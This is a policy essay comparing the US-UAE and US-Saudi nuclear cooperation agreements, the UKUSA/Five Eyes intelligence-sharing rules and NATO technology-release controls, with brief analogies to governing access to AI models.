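The Emirates' promise not to enrich uranium makes cheating easier to recognise. Any enrichment plant there would be a breach, whereas in a country that enriches legally, inspectors have to keep checking that a plant makes only reactor fuel. The promise probably cost the Emirates little money. *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard* (Menton, 2026) points out that most states find it cheaper to buy enriched uranium on the world market than to make it. But the Emirates did give up a right, because the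 Non-Proliferation Treaty lets members without nuclear weapons enrich uranium under inspection.

The Emirates also had to bring an Additional Protocol into force before the United States would license nuclear exports to them. In the early 1990s the IAEA learned that Iraq and North Korea had pursued weapons out of its inspectors' sight, and in 1997 its members finished drafting the protocol to close that gap. With a protocol in force, the agency can:

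- inspect places that support a nuclear programme but hold no nuclear material, such as centrifuge workshops and uranium mines;
- visit any building on a nuclear site at short notice;
- demand information about nuclear research and imports;
- ask to enter undeclared places, and take environmental samples across a wide area to look for traces of secret work.

Members of Congress often use "gold standard" to mean the ban on enrichment and reprocessing together with the protocol. Few partners have accepted the ban, and of the 26 agreements that Menton counts, only those with the Emirates and Taiwan meet the full standard. All American partners except Argentina and Brazil have accepted the protocol. While defending the Saudi deal, US Energy Secretary Chris Wright claimed that only two partners had accepted the protocol, apparently confusing it with the ban. Keeping the option to enrich is therefore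 common, but a partner that refuses the protocol is asking for an exception to what Washington has required since the presidency of George W. Bush.

Neither condition is among the nine that Section 123 requires, so a President can drop both without an exemption, which would need a vote in Congress.

To guard against being the only country in the region to accept such terms, the Emirates obtained a clause that lets them reopen their agreement if the United States gives another Middle Eastern state a better deal. The clause is weaker than the most-favoured-nation clauses in trade treaties, which usually pass on a better offer automatically. The Emirates would have to negotiate, and would stay bound by the existing terms in the meantime.

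### More than ten years of Saudi refusal

Saudi Arabia wanted to make its own nuclear fuel, a right the Emirates had given up. Its 2017 national plan called for two large power reactors and a study of domestic fuel production. In 2023 the energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, said the kingdom intended to develop the entire fuel cycle and export enriched uranium. The commercial case looked poor, since a joint report by the IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency had called known Saudi uranium deposits "severely uneconomic" to mine. A more worrying possible motive was to be able to build nuclear weapons. In 2018 Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman told CBS that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, "we will follow suit as soon as possible". The Arms Control Association (2026) opposes the deal but says there is no evidence of Saudi Arabia breaking its treaty obligations.

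Talks had already stalled over enrichment when *US-Saudi civil nuclear negotiations* (Einhorn, 2018) proposed a compromise. The Biden administration also looked for a way around the problem but did not find one. As a senator, Marco Rubio wrote a bill with the Democrat Edward Markey to require Riyadh to accept the protocol and forgo enrichment and reprocessing, but Congress did not pass it. In 2026 Rubio, by then Secretary of State, and Wright sent the President a joint memorandum on an agreement that contained neither condition, and Markey led the Senate opposition to the agreement.

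The two governments announced in November 2025, during the crown prince's visit to Washington, that they had finished negotiating. About a week later President Trump sent Congress the report that a 2019 law requires when a partner has no Additional Protocol. The Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Saudi Deal Said to Loosen Nonproliferation Vows* noted that this report already described extra safeguards on enrichment, suggesting that the deal included enrichment. Wright signed the agreement on 20 July 2026 and Prince Abdulaziz on 22 July, and Trump submitted it to Congress on 24 August.

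| | Emirates, 2009 | Saudi Arabia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Forgone permanently | Possible after a two-year joint study, if both governments agree in writing |
| Reprocessing | Forgone permanently | No promise to forgo it, but American approval for American-linked material |
| Additional Protocol | A condition of American exports | Not required |
| Extra inspections | Anywhere in the country | Only sites used for cooperation with the United States |
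| Choice of suppliers | No special commitment | "Qualified suppliers" |

### Inspections at covered sites

The two governments wrote a bilateral safeguards agreement in place of the protocol. The IAEA will carry it out, and the agency's board must approve it before any nuclear cooperation starts. The safeguards apply to "covered sites", the places where Saudi Arabia works with the United States under the nuclear agreement. Any enrichment, fuel-making or reprocessing under the nuclear agreement must take place at one of these sites.

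Within 180 days Saudi Arabia must give the IAEA a list of these sites, a description of each building and a ten-year plan for its fuel activities, and it must update the information every year. Inspectors can enter a covered site on 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there, and can take environmental samples. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, spoke of "added layers of very stringent verification", which is a fair description for the covered sites. The text provides for snap inspections at any power plant that counts as a covered site, although Reuters' *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (2026) reports that opponents criticise the deal for not requiring them at the planned plants.

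The serious gap is at sites the bilateral agreement does not cover. One is near al Uyaynah, where unconfirmed reports describe an undeclared nuclear site. With an Additional Protocol, the agency could ask to go there. If a visit to a covered site leaves a question open, the United States and Saudi Arabia must "immediately consult" with the agency about how to resolve it, but that gives inspectors no right to enter anywhere. The extra checks would also not apply to uranium mines that the Saudis run alone or to centrifuge research that uses no uranium.

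This gap matters more because of Saudi Arabia's record on ordinary inspections. The country long relied on a light arrangement meant for countries with almost no nuclear material and, despite repeated IAEA requests, did not move to full safeguards until 2024. Menton also finds the published terms vague about how the governments will define covered sites and who will pay for the additional inspections.

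### The route to enrichment

The agreement Trump sent to Congress sets out a "potential future pathway" to enrichment, although he wrote online that there would be "no enrichment of material". Once the agreement takes effect, the two governments will begin a two-year study of enrichment and of conversion, the step that prepares uranium for enriching. They will consider whether a Saudi plant makes commercial sense and how it would affect American interests and the risk of weapons spreading. After that, enrichment can go ahead only if both governments agree in writing.

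The first limit would be 5 percent uranium-235, enough for most power reactors. The governments could raise it to 20 percent after another study. That would be a large step, because enriching uranium to 20 percent takes most of the work needed to reach 90 percent, which is weapons-grade.

Menton finds it hard to imagine the study recommending a Saudi enrichment plant at present, and Wright has said there is no near-term reason for one in a country without a reactor. The agreement does not oblige the United States to supply enrichment technology. But Washington has never given that technology to a country without nuclear weapons, and it has now agreed to study doing so. If it refuses in two years, it will have to give Riyadh reasons, whereas until now it could simply cite its policy.

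If the answer is yes, the United States would reportedly build and run the plant as a "black box", with Saudi staff kept away from the centrifuges. Nephew (2026), in *The Real U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is Better Than We Thought*, finds this somewhat reassuring. He criticised the leaked terms in July but found the official text better than he had feared. It forbids the transfer of "restricted data", a legal category that includes secret methods of enriching uranium, so an American company could not lawfully explain to the Saudis how the plant works.

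The Arms Control Association answers that know-how could still leak through the joint study or through questions from the Saudi nuclear regulator, and that Saudi Arabia could seize the plant if relations broke down. The legal ban would not help in a seizure. An American model running in a foreign data centre poses a similar problem. The partner normally receives only the model's output, but the machines are on territory its government controls.

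### The confidential letters

The governments also exchanged two confidential letters about carrying out the agreement. The administration gave them to Congress but has not published them. One reportedly deals with the preference for American suppliers. The Wall Street Journal reported that if the joint study does not support an American-built enrichment plant, Saudi Arabia could, after ten years, develop its own or work with another supplier. That term is not in the published agreement, so it may be in the letters.

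Nephew's defence of the deal depends heavily on exclusivity, which he argues effectively gives the United States a veto over Saudi nuclear projects because the Saudis have tied their programme to American consent. If the Journal is right, the veto on enrichment ends about a third of the way through the 30-year agreement. The additional inspections would not apply to a plant built afterwards with another supplier's help unless that supplier insisted on them. Voters and neighbouring governments, unlike members of Congress, cannot weigh this for themselves.

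### Congress and the 90 days

The Saudi agreement meets all nine conditions of Section 123, so it needs no vote in Congress to take effect. The 90-day review from 24 August would have ended in late November if every day counted, but longer recesses do not count.

House Democrats introduced a resolution of disapproval in September (Zengerle, *US Democrats look to stop Trump's Saudi nuclear deal*, 2026). Democratic senators Markey and Jeff Merkley followed in the Senate on 15 October (Senator Jeff Merkley's office, *Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, 2026). Opponents used the Emirati agreement as their benchmark. Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, wanted Congress to approve the deal only with the same safeguards the Emirates had accepted (WNYC, *Trump administration signs commercial nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia*).

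Some Republicans had once held the same view. In November 2025, Jim Risch, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, and Jeanne Shaheen, its senior Democrat, both said a Saudi agreement should meet the gold standard. Section 123 requires hearings, but a year later Congress had still not held a public one, according to an Arms Control Association brief of 30 November.

On 1 December Merkley and Markey said they expected a Senate vote within days. Reuters judged the resolution unlikely to win majorities in both houses, which Republicans control until January. Even if it passed, Trump could veto it. The agreement was not in force on 3 December. On that date, *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), from AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states, forecast that it would take effect later that month.

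The date matters because Democrats won both houses in November, and an unfinished review would start again under the new Congress. Merkley and Markey have promised to keep seeking restrictions. The new Congress could attach conditions to export licences, as Congress did with China in 1985, but Trump could veto those conditions too.

On 23 July, the day after announcing the deal, Trump wrote that it was "totally subject to" Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel in 2020. The agreement does not mention the accords, and the Saudi government has avoided contradicting him in public. Since a Section 123 agreement does not oblige the United States to deliver anything, Trump could withhold reactors over this condition without breaking the agreement, even if Saudi Arabia kept every written promise.

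### The case for the deal, and the objections

The administration's case is mainly commercial. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) describes a "multi-billion-dollar partnership" lasting decades, with American jobs and more nuclear exports. Reuters puts the planned construction of Westinghouse AP1000 reactors at tens of billions of dollars. The department also says the agreement upholds the highest standards of non-proliferation, which is hard to accept when Saudi Arabia has turned down a protocol that nearly every other American partner has adopted.

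The strategic argument is better. Saudi Arabia had invited bids for its first two reactors from Russia's Rosatom, China National Nuclear Corporation, France's EDF and South Korea's KEPCO. Menton, who is critical of parts of the deal, accepts that other suppliers would be keen to step in and have not historically asked for the same assurances as the United States. On this view, Washington could either inspect part of the Saudi programme closely or have little say over any of it. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that opposed the deal, reported that the administration had also hinted that Riyadh might turn to China for the sensitive fuel technologies.

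The Arms Control Association doubts that American companies will gain much. The agreement's definition of a "qualified supplier" includes any company that both governments accept in writing, although PBS's *Critics warn U.S. nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia could fuel proliferation* described the agreement as exclusively for American companies. One of the letters also reportedly lets Saudi Arabia choose foreign firms that offer more competitive terms. The association expects American reactors to cost more and take longer to build than Russian or South Korean ones. It also notes that the Bush administration predicted reactor sales to India, but no American company has sold a reactor there since the 2008 agreement.

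Its other main objection is that the threat from rivals is much weaker for enrichment than for reactors. Russia and China already had nuclear cooperation with Saudi Arabia and had not supplied enrichment technology. Rosatom prefers to sell reactors with fuel for their whole lifetime, so it would lose business if its customers made their own fuel. Since 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which includes Russia and China, has had a guideline against exporting enrichment technology to countries without an Additional Protocol.

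This is the strongest point against the deal. Competition could explain why Washington gave way on the protocol for ordinary reactors, since a Russian or Chinese seller would not have insisted on it, but it does not explain the route to enrichment, which nobody else was offering. Riyadh may have refused to buy reactors without that route, in which case the administration had to decide whether the sales were worth both concessions.

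The 2011 guideline is not binding, and while a country has no protocol, it lets a supplier rely on other "appropriate safeguards agreements" made in cooperation with the IAEA. The administration could argue that the bilateral agreement qualifies once the IAEA's board approves it, but the published assessment it sent to Congress does not address the guideline.

### When a supplier has rivals

A buyer with several sellers compares their conditions as well as their prices. A strict supplier has to offer a better product, accept fewer customers or loosen its terms, and customers who have accepted the strict terms will notice if it loosens them. CFR's *The Saudi Nuclear Deal Would Set a Dangerous New Proliferation Precedent* raises the questions of whether the Emirates will now seek looser terms too and what the next country will want.

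The Emirates have a written basis for asking for the same concessions. American negotiators made them to Riyadh even though the Emirati clause should have strengthened their position, since they could say that they would have to offer any concession to the Emirates as well. But the clause commits the United States only to reopening the agreement with the Emirates, and a second negotiation must have seemed minor beside the Saudi contracts.

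South Korea might also ask for more. Its agreement allows it to enrich American-linked uranium to just under 20 percent if a joint commission approves. Washington opposed South Korean enrichment for years, until Trump changed the policy in November 2025, the same month as the Saudi announcement. The talks with Seoul do not cover transferring American technology. If the joint study with Riyadh leads to an American-built plant, the United States will have offered more to Saudi Arabia, which has no reactors, than to South Korea, which builds them for export.

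The looser terms may also weaken Washington's position with Iran. Trump has suggested that he wants Iran to suspend enrichment for 15 to 20 years, and the Arms Control Association argues that any deal should also include the protocol. Iran has long refused to be singled out for tougher rules than other countries without nuclear weapons, and it can now cite the Saudi terms to support its case.

The damage may be limited. The gold standard was never the normal American agreement, so most partners have nothing to gain by citing its absence in Saudi Arabia. Menton adds that some of the Saudi terms would be hard to copy. Inspecting only the sites of American cooperation makes some sense if American companies dominate the programme, but Washington may not find it sufficient in a country that also buys from others, and a negotiator could refuse the next partner on that ground. That argument is harder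 to make because the exclusivity terms are not public and Saudi Arabia can reportedly bring in other suppliers.

A standard holds better when all the suppliers keep to it. India had few places left to buy fuel after the other exporting countries also made full inspection a condition in 1992. The United States pushed for the 2011 guideline on enrichment for the same reason. If it now makes an exception for a favoured partner, Russia and China can make exceptions for theirs, and Washington will be badly placed to object.

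AI developers face more immediate competition than reactor builders. A power station takes years to build, and changing the supplier halfway through is very expensive. A ministry that dislikes the conditions on an American model can download the weights of a Chinese one the same day, without promising anything. It would give up some capability, so it will accept strict American conditions only while it values the better model more than freedom from inspection.

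## How the Five Eyes share intelligence

In the nuclear cases the United States supplied its partner, but the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) all supply one another. They mainly exchange signals intelligence, which comes from intercepting communications and other electronic signals. The partnership grew out of an agreement, first called BRUSA and later UKUSA, that British and American officials signed on 5 March 1946.

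The American National Security Agency (NSA) and its British counterpart, GCHQ, published the agreement's early papers, covering 1940 to 1956, only in June 2010. A lawsuit by Privacy International, a British campaign group, and a Yale Law School clinic later led to the release of some appendices from 1956 to 1961. Privacy International's *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance* (2018) says the group had still not seen the current agreement. The public wording is therefore at least 65 years old, and the agencies may have changed much of it since.

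### The parties

Two boards, one American and one British, made the agreement. In the draft they approved in November 1945, NSA's *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Agreement* (1945), the American board acts for the State, War and Navy Departments and any other American body that might do communication intelligence work. The London Signal Intelligence Board acts for the Foreign Office and the armed services' ministries. Each board promised to deal with the other country's agencies only through the other board, so no department could make a separate deal.

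By the mid-1950s NSA and GCHQ were running the exchange. In May 1955 the boards let the two agencies' directors change the technical appendices by mutual agreement, within existing policy. In October 1956 the agencies informally agreed on a redraft of the whole agreement. NSA's *UKUSA Agreement* (1955) includes both the redraft and the 1955 amendment. According to the covering letter, the new wording would commit the United States and Britain "as a whole", not only the bodies represented on the boards. The boards still had to approve it, and the released papers do not show whether they did.

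It is hard to tell whether UKUSA binds the United States and the United Kingdom as a Section 123 agreement would, because committees signed it in secret and Congress never reviewed it.

### Sharing by default

The boards agreed to exchange the results of six kinds of work on foreign communications: collecting messages, acquiring documents and equipment, traffic analysis (studying who communicates with whom without reading the messages), code-breaking, decryption and translation, and research into how foreign networks operate. Under the appendices of February 1946 (NSA, *Appendix A to British-U.S. C.I. Agreement*, 1946), each side sent the other all its "raw traffic", meaning unprocessed intercepted messages, without waiting for a request. Neither side had to reveal where or how it had intercepted them. Each also reported continuously which codes it was working on, with roughly how many people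 and how much success.

A party could withhold results only if the other party agreed to the exception. It could withhold a method or technique on its own decision when its "special interests" required it, but it had to notify the other party and describe what it was withholding in as much detail as it judged sufficient. The parties said they intended to keep both kinds of exception to "the absolute minimum".

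Methods called for more caution because a decrypted message reveals one conversation, while a method of breaking the code lets whoever has it read every message in that code. A leak could also prompt the target to change the code. Access to AI models divides similarly into access to a model's answers and access to its weights.

The boards also restricted the use of the results. Neither side could give them to someone who would exploit them commercially unless the other consented. Before attacking a target that an intercept had revealed, commanders were to send reconnaissance or use another deception, wherever practicable, so that the enemy would attribute the attack to a different source. Under the 1946 rules, a passing tactical advantage did not normally justify risking a source of intelligence.

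### How Canada, Australia and New Zealand came in

The 1945 draft treated Canada, Australia and New Zealand, then known as Dominions, as neither parties to the agreement nor third parties. London dealt with them and kept Washington informed. The American board promised to make no arrangement with an Australian or New Zealand agency without London's approval, and to hear London's views before completing one with Canada. The three Dominions had to accept the rules on third parties, security and commercial use.

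Canada, Australia and New Zealand accepted the British-American rules at a conference in February and March 1946, after officials had explained the terms to them "in so far as they were affected", according to *ATIpper #7* (2017) on Lux Ex Umbra, a Canadian blog about signals intelligence. NSA gave later dates in its 2010 statement, writing that the agreement had been extended to Canada in 1948 and to Australia and New Zealand in 1956. Lux Ex Umbra finds that the UKUSA agreement has always had only two parties, but cannot explain a five-party agreement that a Canadian history dates to 1948. Most likely, the three countries accepted the rules in 1946 and built up direct relations with the Americans afterwards.

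Canada made its own agreement with the United States. In January 1947 George Crean, a Canadian official, told the American board, by then called USCIB, that Canada wanted to feel free to ask for any decrypted intelligence the American centres produced, according to the board's minutes. He said this would not need a formal agreement, but two years later the two countries made one through an exchange of letters, which Canada's signals agency has published as CSE's *CANUSA Agreement* (1949). Its terms are much less generous than the British ones. Each side sends translations and summaries that the other requests or that it thinks would interest the other, but it may refuse if release would harm its national interest.

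Australia and New Zealand worked through a joint centre in Melbourne, which had an integrated British, Australian and New Zealand staff. NSA decided which of the centre's tasks fell within the field of collaboration, and GCHQ controlled technical matters. NSA's *Revision of Appendix J to the UKUSA Agreement* (1955) records that the British and American boards settled the details after a three-way conference in Melbourne.

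| Exchange | What each side sends | How it may hold something back |
|---|---|---|
| US and Britain: results | Everything, without request | Only if the other side agrees |
| US and Britain: methods | Everything | By its own decision, with a notice describing what it keeps |
| US and Canada, 1949 | Mainly what the other requests or needs for its tasks | By its own decision, if release would harm its national interest |
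| US and the Melbourne centre, 1950s | Everything on the tasks NSA accepts as shared | By its own decision, in special circumstances |

In 1946, Britain had code-breaking abilities that the United States badly wanted. Canada, Australia and New Zealand had less to offer, and the terms left the United States freer to refuse them than Britain. All four are still called "second parties", as in NSA's *UKUSA Agreement Release*, to distinguish them from third parties such as Germany.

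### Originator control

Suppose GCHQ intercepts messages about an illegal arms shipment and sends NSA a report. Poland, an American ally, asks Washington for any intelligence on the shipment. NSA cannot pass on the report until GCHQ agrees. GCHQ might refuse, fearing that the smugglers would work out which channel it was reading. Or it might agree if NSA first rewrites the report without details such as names, times and positions, so that nobody can trace it to an intercept. Poland would then need consent before giving the rewritten version to a fourth country.

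Under **originator control**, whoever produced a piece of information decides who else may see it. When applied to outside countries, this is often called the third-party rule. UKUSA also required each side to share with the other the results of anything it did with a third party, and originally neither could reveal to an outsider that the agreement existed.

If Canada asked for the report instead, NSA would still have to consult GCHQ. Although Canada is not a third party, NSA and GCHQ had promised not to give each other's reports to Canada, Australia or New Zealand without consent, except where they had agreed otherwise.

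Other pacts besides UKUSA have such a rule. The 1961 General Security Agreement, which Privacy International obtained through its lawsuit, covers all kinds of classified information passing between the British and American governments. The recipient promises not to release the information to a third government without approval, to protect it about as well as the sender does, to use it only for the purpose given, and to respect patents and trade secrets. Most intelligence pacts probably contain something similar, and NATO has its own rules for classified material.

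A supplier can use the rule to extend a cut-off to intelligence its allies hold, but it relies on them to obey. In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week. The Financial Times reported that Washington also barred allies from passing American intelligence to Kyiv, although officials expected allies with people in Ukraine to pass on some of it anyway.

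The rule against passing intelligence on gives the originator less protection against misuse by the recipient itself. Canada gave the United States inaccurate information about Maher Arar, a Canadian engineer. American officials detained him for 12 days in 2002 and then sent him to Syria, where interrogators tortured him. A promise not to pass the information on would not have helped, because the recipient was the one that misused it. A limit on how the United States could use the information might have helped, but a Canadian inquiry found that the police had sent it without their usual written restrictions.

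Privacy International's main objection is that governments also count their own oversight bodies as third parties. A parliamentary committee investigating its country's spies may need a foreign agency's permission to read the file, and the agency has little reason to give it. The group suggests an explicit exception for oversight bodies in both countries. This would pose little risk to the originator if the committee's members had the same clearance as the officials they supervise.

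### Checking without inspectors

The two boards relied largely on putting their own people inside each other's agencies. They set up no inspectorate and named no court or arbitrator. Under the 1956 redraft, each country keeps a senior liaison officer in the other. Liaison officers normally have unrestricted access to the parts of the host agency that produce intelligence, apart from those holding material the host has withheld. The directors could also assign code-breaking specialists to each other's units. An officer who works in the building every day will probably notice if fewer reports come through, which a visiting inspector might miss.

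Technology has since brought American and British staff closer together. In 2006, the two countries signed an agreement to let cleared personnel from both use the same computer network for military and intelligence information (Banusiewicz, 2006, *Agreements to Enhance U.S., British Forces Interoperability*).

The other half of the system is a common set of security rules. In 1946 the boards gave code words to the two grades of finished intelligence, CREAM for decrypted messages, which were top secret, and IVORY for traffic analysis, which was secret. Only people who needed the material for their work could see it. Apart from agreed exceptions, they first had to go through a special security enquiry. They were then "indoctrinated", meaning told about the source and bound to silence indefinitely, even if a newspaper published the information. Each board kept a full list of its indoctrinated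 people and told the other which departments they worked in and roughly how many there were. It also showed the other its security regulations before issuing them.

The United States and Canada adopted a version of the rules, *Principles of Security and Dissemination* (1953), that made the common standards a minimum, which either country could exceed. Britain required Canada, Australia and New Zealand to accept its handling regulations unequivocally, and the appendix on Commonwealth countries made continued British collaboration "dependent on their adherence".

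These checks have failed badly at times. Jeffrey Delisle, a Canadian naval officer with access to shared Five Eyes material, sold secrets to Russia for more than four years before his arrest in 2012. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists thousands of American and British documents in 2013. Both had passed the vetting. Canada and the United States kept their places in the partnership, so members seem to punish deliberate disloyalty by a government more severely than a failure of security.

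NSA's *British - U.S. Communications Intelligence Agreement Memo* (2005), a draft directive leaked by Snowden, shows a limit to the trust between the two countries. It describes policies under which either country may act alone against the other's citizens. The 1945 draft of UKUSA excludes American and Commonwealth communications from the "foreign communications" whose products the parties share, but it contains no promise not to spy on them. Associated Press' *Details of Cold War intelligence pact published* nevertheless describes UKUSA as a deal not to spy on one another.

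The strongest sanction is the prospect of receiving less intelligence, and it works in both directions because each member has something the others want. The United States collects far more than anyone else, but it needs its partners' territory. The United States and Australia jointly run a base at Pine Gap in central Australia, from which the United States controls satellites over several continents. In 1998 they extended the agreement for ten years, and after that until one of them terminates it. NSA and GCHQ also avoided dividing their work in a way that left one of them solely responsible for a major task. The 1955 appendix on code-breaking calls such a division "undesirable and impracticable".

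### Three quarrels and what they interrupted

Either party could end UKUSA completely at any time by giving notice, with no waiting period. It only had to think its interests would be "best served" by doing so. The Canadian text provides for "reasonable notice". Neither text has a procedure for temporary suspension, and UKUSA did not allow a party to withhold results without the other's consent. Yet when the partners have quarrelled, they have stopped sharing some intelligence and left the agreement in force.

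In the summer of 1973 Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, ordered a halt to some intelligence sharing with Britain. He was angry that Edward Heath's government was coordinating its reply to his "Year of Europe" proposals with its new European partners before discussing it with Washington. Historians disagree on whether the halt lasted days or weeks, how much sharing stopped, and whether there was a second interruption during the Middle East war that October. Most of the exchange between NSA and GCHQ seems to have continued, probably because the two agencies' work had become too interdependent to separate easily. The agencies' own records of the episode remain largely secret.

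New Zealand's punishment lasted much longer. In February 1985 David Lange's government refused a visit by the destroyer USS *Buchanan* because Washington would not say whether it carried nuclear weapons. The United States cancelled joint exercises and cut off most of the military intelligence it had been giving New Zealand. In August 1986 it also suspended its promise to defend the country under ANZUS, the 1951 treaty between the two countries and Australia. Lange kept his ban on nuclear-armed ships, and parliament made it law in 1987.

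But New Zealand stayed in the Five Eyes. Its signals agency, the GCSB, kept working with the other four partners and opened a satellite interception station at Waihopai in 1989. The journalist Nicky Hager, who interviewed agency staff for the book *Secret Power* (1996), concluded that cooperation on signals had suffered much less than the public was led to believe. The other partners could still send New Zealand their own reports, although under the rules of the 1950s they would have needed American consent to pass on American ones. A leaked American diplomatic cable dates the full restoration of intelligence ties to August 2009, some 24 years after the cut, when New Zealand's ban was still in place.

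The cut-off therefore failed to change the policy that provoked it, much as the fuel cut-off failed with India. It may have worked better as a warning to other US allies. None of them copied New Zealand's law, though their own reasons for wanting American nuclear protection may have mattered as much.

The known cases from 2025 are narrower, and none has full official confirmation. CBS News reported in August 2025 that Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, had ordered American agencies not to share intelligence about the Russia-Ukraine peace talks with the other four members. In November CNN reported that Britain had stopped giving the United States intelligence on boats suspected of carrying drugs in the Caribbean, because it did not want to take part in strikes it thought illegal. Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State, dismissed the story, and the British government declined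 to discuss intelligence matters. The length of each restriction is not publicly known. Each covered a single subject while other sharing continued, and in the Caribbean case the smaller partner withheld the intelligence.

Canada's position in 2026 is less clear. IBTimes UK's *'Slap in the Face'* (2026) describes a classified memo in which Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth reportedly put new limits on defence engagement with Canada amid a trade dispute. The limits need not affect signals intelligence, which Canada exchanges through its own arrangement with NSA. New Zealand's experience suggests that such sharing can continue for decades while defence ties are restricted.

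Allies are nonetheless reassessing their intelligence needs and preparing to depend less on Washington, according to the Atlantic Council's *Without allies and partners, the US risks being alienated* (2026). This will be slow, because they would have to replace satellites and listening stations that took decades to build. In the meantime, they have to follow Washington's consent rules for everything it has already sent them. By contrast, when Britain's testers at AISI lost their early access to American models in September 2026, they had no rule of their own to invoke and no material of their own to withhold.

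## How NATO allies receive American technology, and how Turkey lost the F-35

American and British signals agencies send each other their results without waiting for a request. By contrast, the United States shares military technology with a NATO ally only after an official decides that the country may have a particular item. Allies are subject to two sets of rules. NATO's rules cover how the 32 members protect secrets that one of them has chosen to share. American law and policy determine whether the United States shares anything and what the ally may do with it afterwards.

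### NATO's rules on secrets

NATO's 1997 *Agreement between the Parties to the North Atlantic Treaty for the Security of Information* sets out the members' basic duties. Each government must protect classified information that comes from NATO, or from another member for a NATO project. It must keep the information's original classification, use the information only for the purposes of the North Atlantic Treaty, and get the originator's consent before disclosing it outside the alliance. The Five Eyes practise the same originator control. The agreement's definition of classified information includes machinery and weapons, so the duties cover a secret radar component as well as a document.

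Each member sets up a national security authority to apply the common standards at home, and its government must vet anyone who needs material graded Confidential or higher. A security policy gives more detailed rules, covering buildings, computer systems and contractors. The North Atlantic Council, the alliance's governing body, approved the policy in 2002 and has since updated it. NATO's Office of Security inspects the members' arrangements.

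A member can leave the 1997 agreement on a year's written notice, but it must keep protecting the information it already holds. The agreement has no procedure for suspending a member that is careless with secrets or has moved closer to a rival power. The other members can respond only by sending it less information, which any of them may do because none promised to send anything.

### Nuclear secrets inside the alliance

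NATO members signed a stricter agreement on nuclear weapons in 1964, the *Agreement between the Parties to the North Atlantic Treaty for Co-operation*, which is still in force. Under it, the United States tells allies what they need to know to plan their defence, train their forces, judge enemy capabilities and build aircraft and missiles that can carry American warheads. In his *Special Message to the Congress Transmitting Agreement on Exchange of Atomic Information*, President Johnson explained that a 1955 agreement had become too narrow for allies to make effective use of the delivery systems they were getting from the United States.

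The allies accepted that the United States would cooperate according to its own laws, including the Atomic Energy Act, and would decide for itself whether sharing carried an unreasonable risk. The United States may also limit which categories of people see particular information. An ally that uses the information to make an invention must let the US government use that invention for defence free of charge. The agreement covers only information, not weapons or weapon parts. It ends only if all the members agree, and even then they must keep protecting the information they received.

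The safeguards are in a security annex, which appears in Tractatenblad's *Overeenkomst tussen Staten die partij zijn bij het Noordatlantisch Verdrag, tot samenwerking* (2020), from the Dutch official treaty series. They are unusually thorough:

- Nobody may copy a Secret or Top Secret document without American approval, except in an emergency.
- By 31 March each year, every member that receives such information sends Washington a list of the documents it received and where they went. It certifies that it has physically counted them all, and explains any that are missing.
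- NATO security staff inspect each recipient at least once every 12 months and send the United States their reports. The recipient then has 30 days to report how it corrected any faults.
- American security teams may visit to see the members' procedures for themselves.

Each new NATO ally goes through a separate congressional review before it can receive these secrets. Croatia joined in 2009, but President Obama did not submit its participation in the 1964 agreement to Congress until September 2013. The White House's *Text of Agreement Between Parties to the North Atlantic Treaty for Cooperation* (2013) shows that he did so under Section 123, which also governs reactor exports, and that Congress had 60 days of continuous session to review it.

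### The American rules on release

The US National Disclosure Policy (NDP-1) covers all classified military information. *National Policy and Procedures for the Disclosure of Classified Military Information*, from DSCA, the Pentagon agency that manages arms sales, describes it as a set of criteria and limits for every department that releases such information abroad. The policy divides the information into eight categories, such as weapons, production know-how and military intelligence. According to the Marine Corps Association's *Foreign Disclosure*, it states what officials may share with each country and up to which classification level. One ally might receive Secret information about weapons but nothing about how to make them. The document is controlled, so allies normally do not see their own limits.

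Even when information falls below a country's limit, an official must judge that releasing it fits American foreign policy and military security, that the recipient can and will protect it, and that the United States gets a clearly defined benefit. The official must also release no more than the purpose requires. DSCU, the Pentagon's university for security cooperation, summarizes the test with a formula in which American interest plus adequate protection equals *potential* access. Even then, the government may refuse the export on other foreign policy grounds.

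The Arms Export Control Act of 1976 restricts what foreign governments may do with American weapons after buying them. A buyer must agree not to transfer the weapons to anyone else, or use them for purposes other than those agreed, without the President's consent. It must also protect them about as well as the United States would. The President may consent to a retransfer only if the United States would itself supply the item to the new recipient.

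Officials check these promises through two programmes. The Pentagon runs Golden Sentry for weapons that the US government sells directly, and the State Department runs Blue Lantern for those that American companies sell under licence. Golden Sentry staff count the most sensitive items, such as portable anti-aircraft missiles, one by one. Blue Lantern staff often check before a sale whether the buyer named in the licence application is real and has a plausible use for the goods.

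### One missile, from request to inspection

Suppose Denmark wants to buy an American air-to-air missile with a secret guidance system, and its defence ministry asks for performance data. A foreign disclosure officer in an American command or agency checks the National Disclosure Policy's limit for Denmark in the weapons category. If the data is above that limit, the officer needs an exception from a committee that includes the State Department, the Pentagon and the armed services. In the meantime, American staff must avoid giving the Danes the impression that the request will be approved.

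The State Department must approve the sale of the missile to Denmark separately from any permission to disclose the data. If the sale is large, Congress gets 15 days' notice because Denmark is a NATO ally, compared with 30 days for most other countries. Congress can try to stop the sale by passing a joint resolution, which the President may veto. Denmark then signs a letter of offer and acceptance that contains the American terms on use, protection, retransfer and inspection.

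The missiles and their manuals do not become NATO information just because a NATO member owns them. Under the Department of Defense's *NATO Security Briefing II*, the United States must consent in writing before a Danish officer can put the missile's secret range into a NATO air-defence plan. An American document marked "Releasable to NATO" already has that consent. Once the figure is in a NATO plan, the 1997 agreement protects it as well. Officers from other member states may see it if they need it for their work, but nobody may pass it to a country outside the alliance without Washington's permission.

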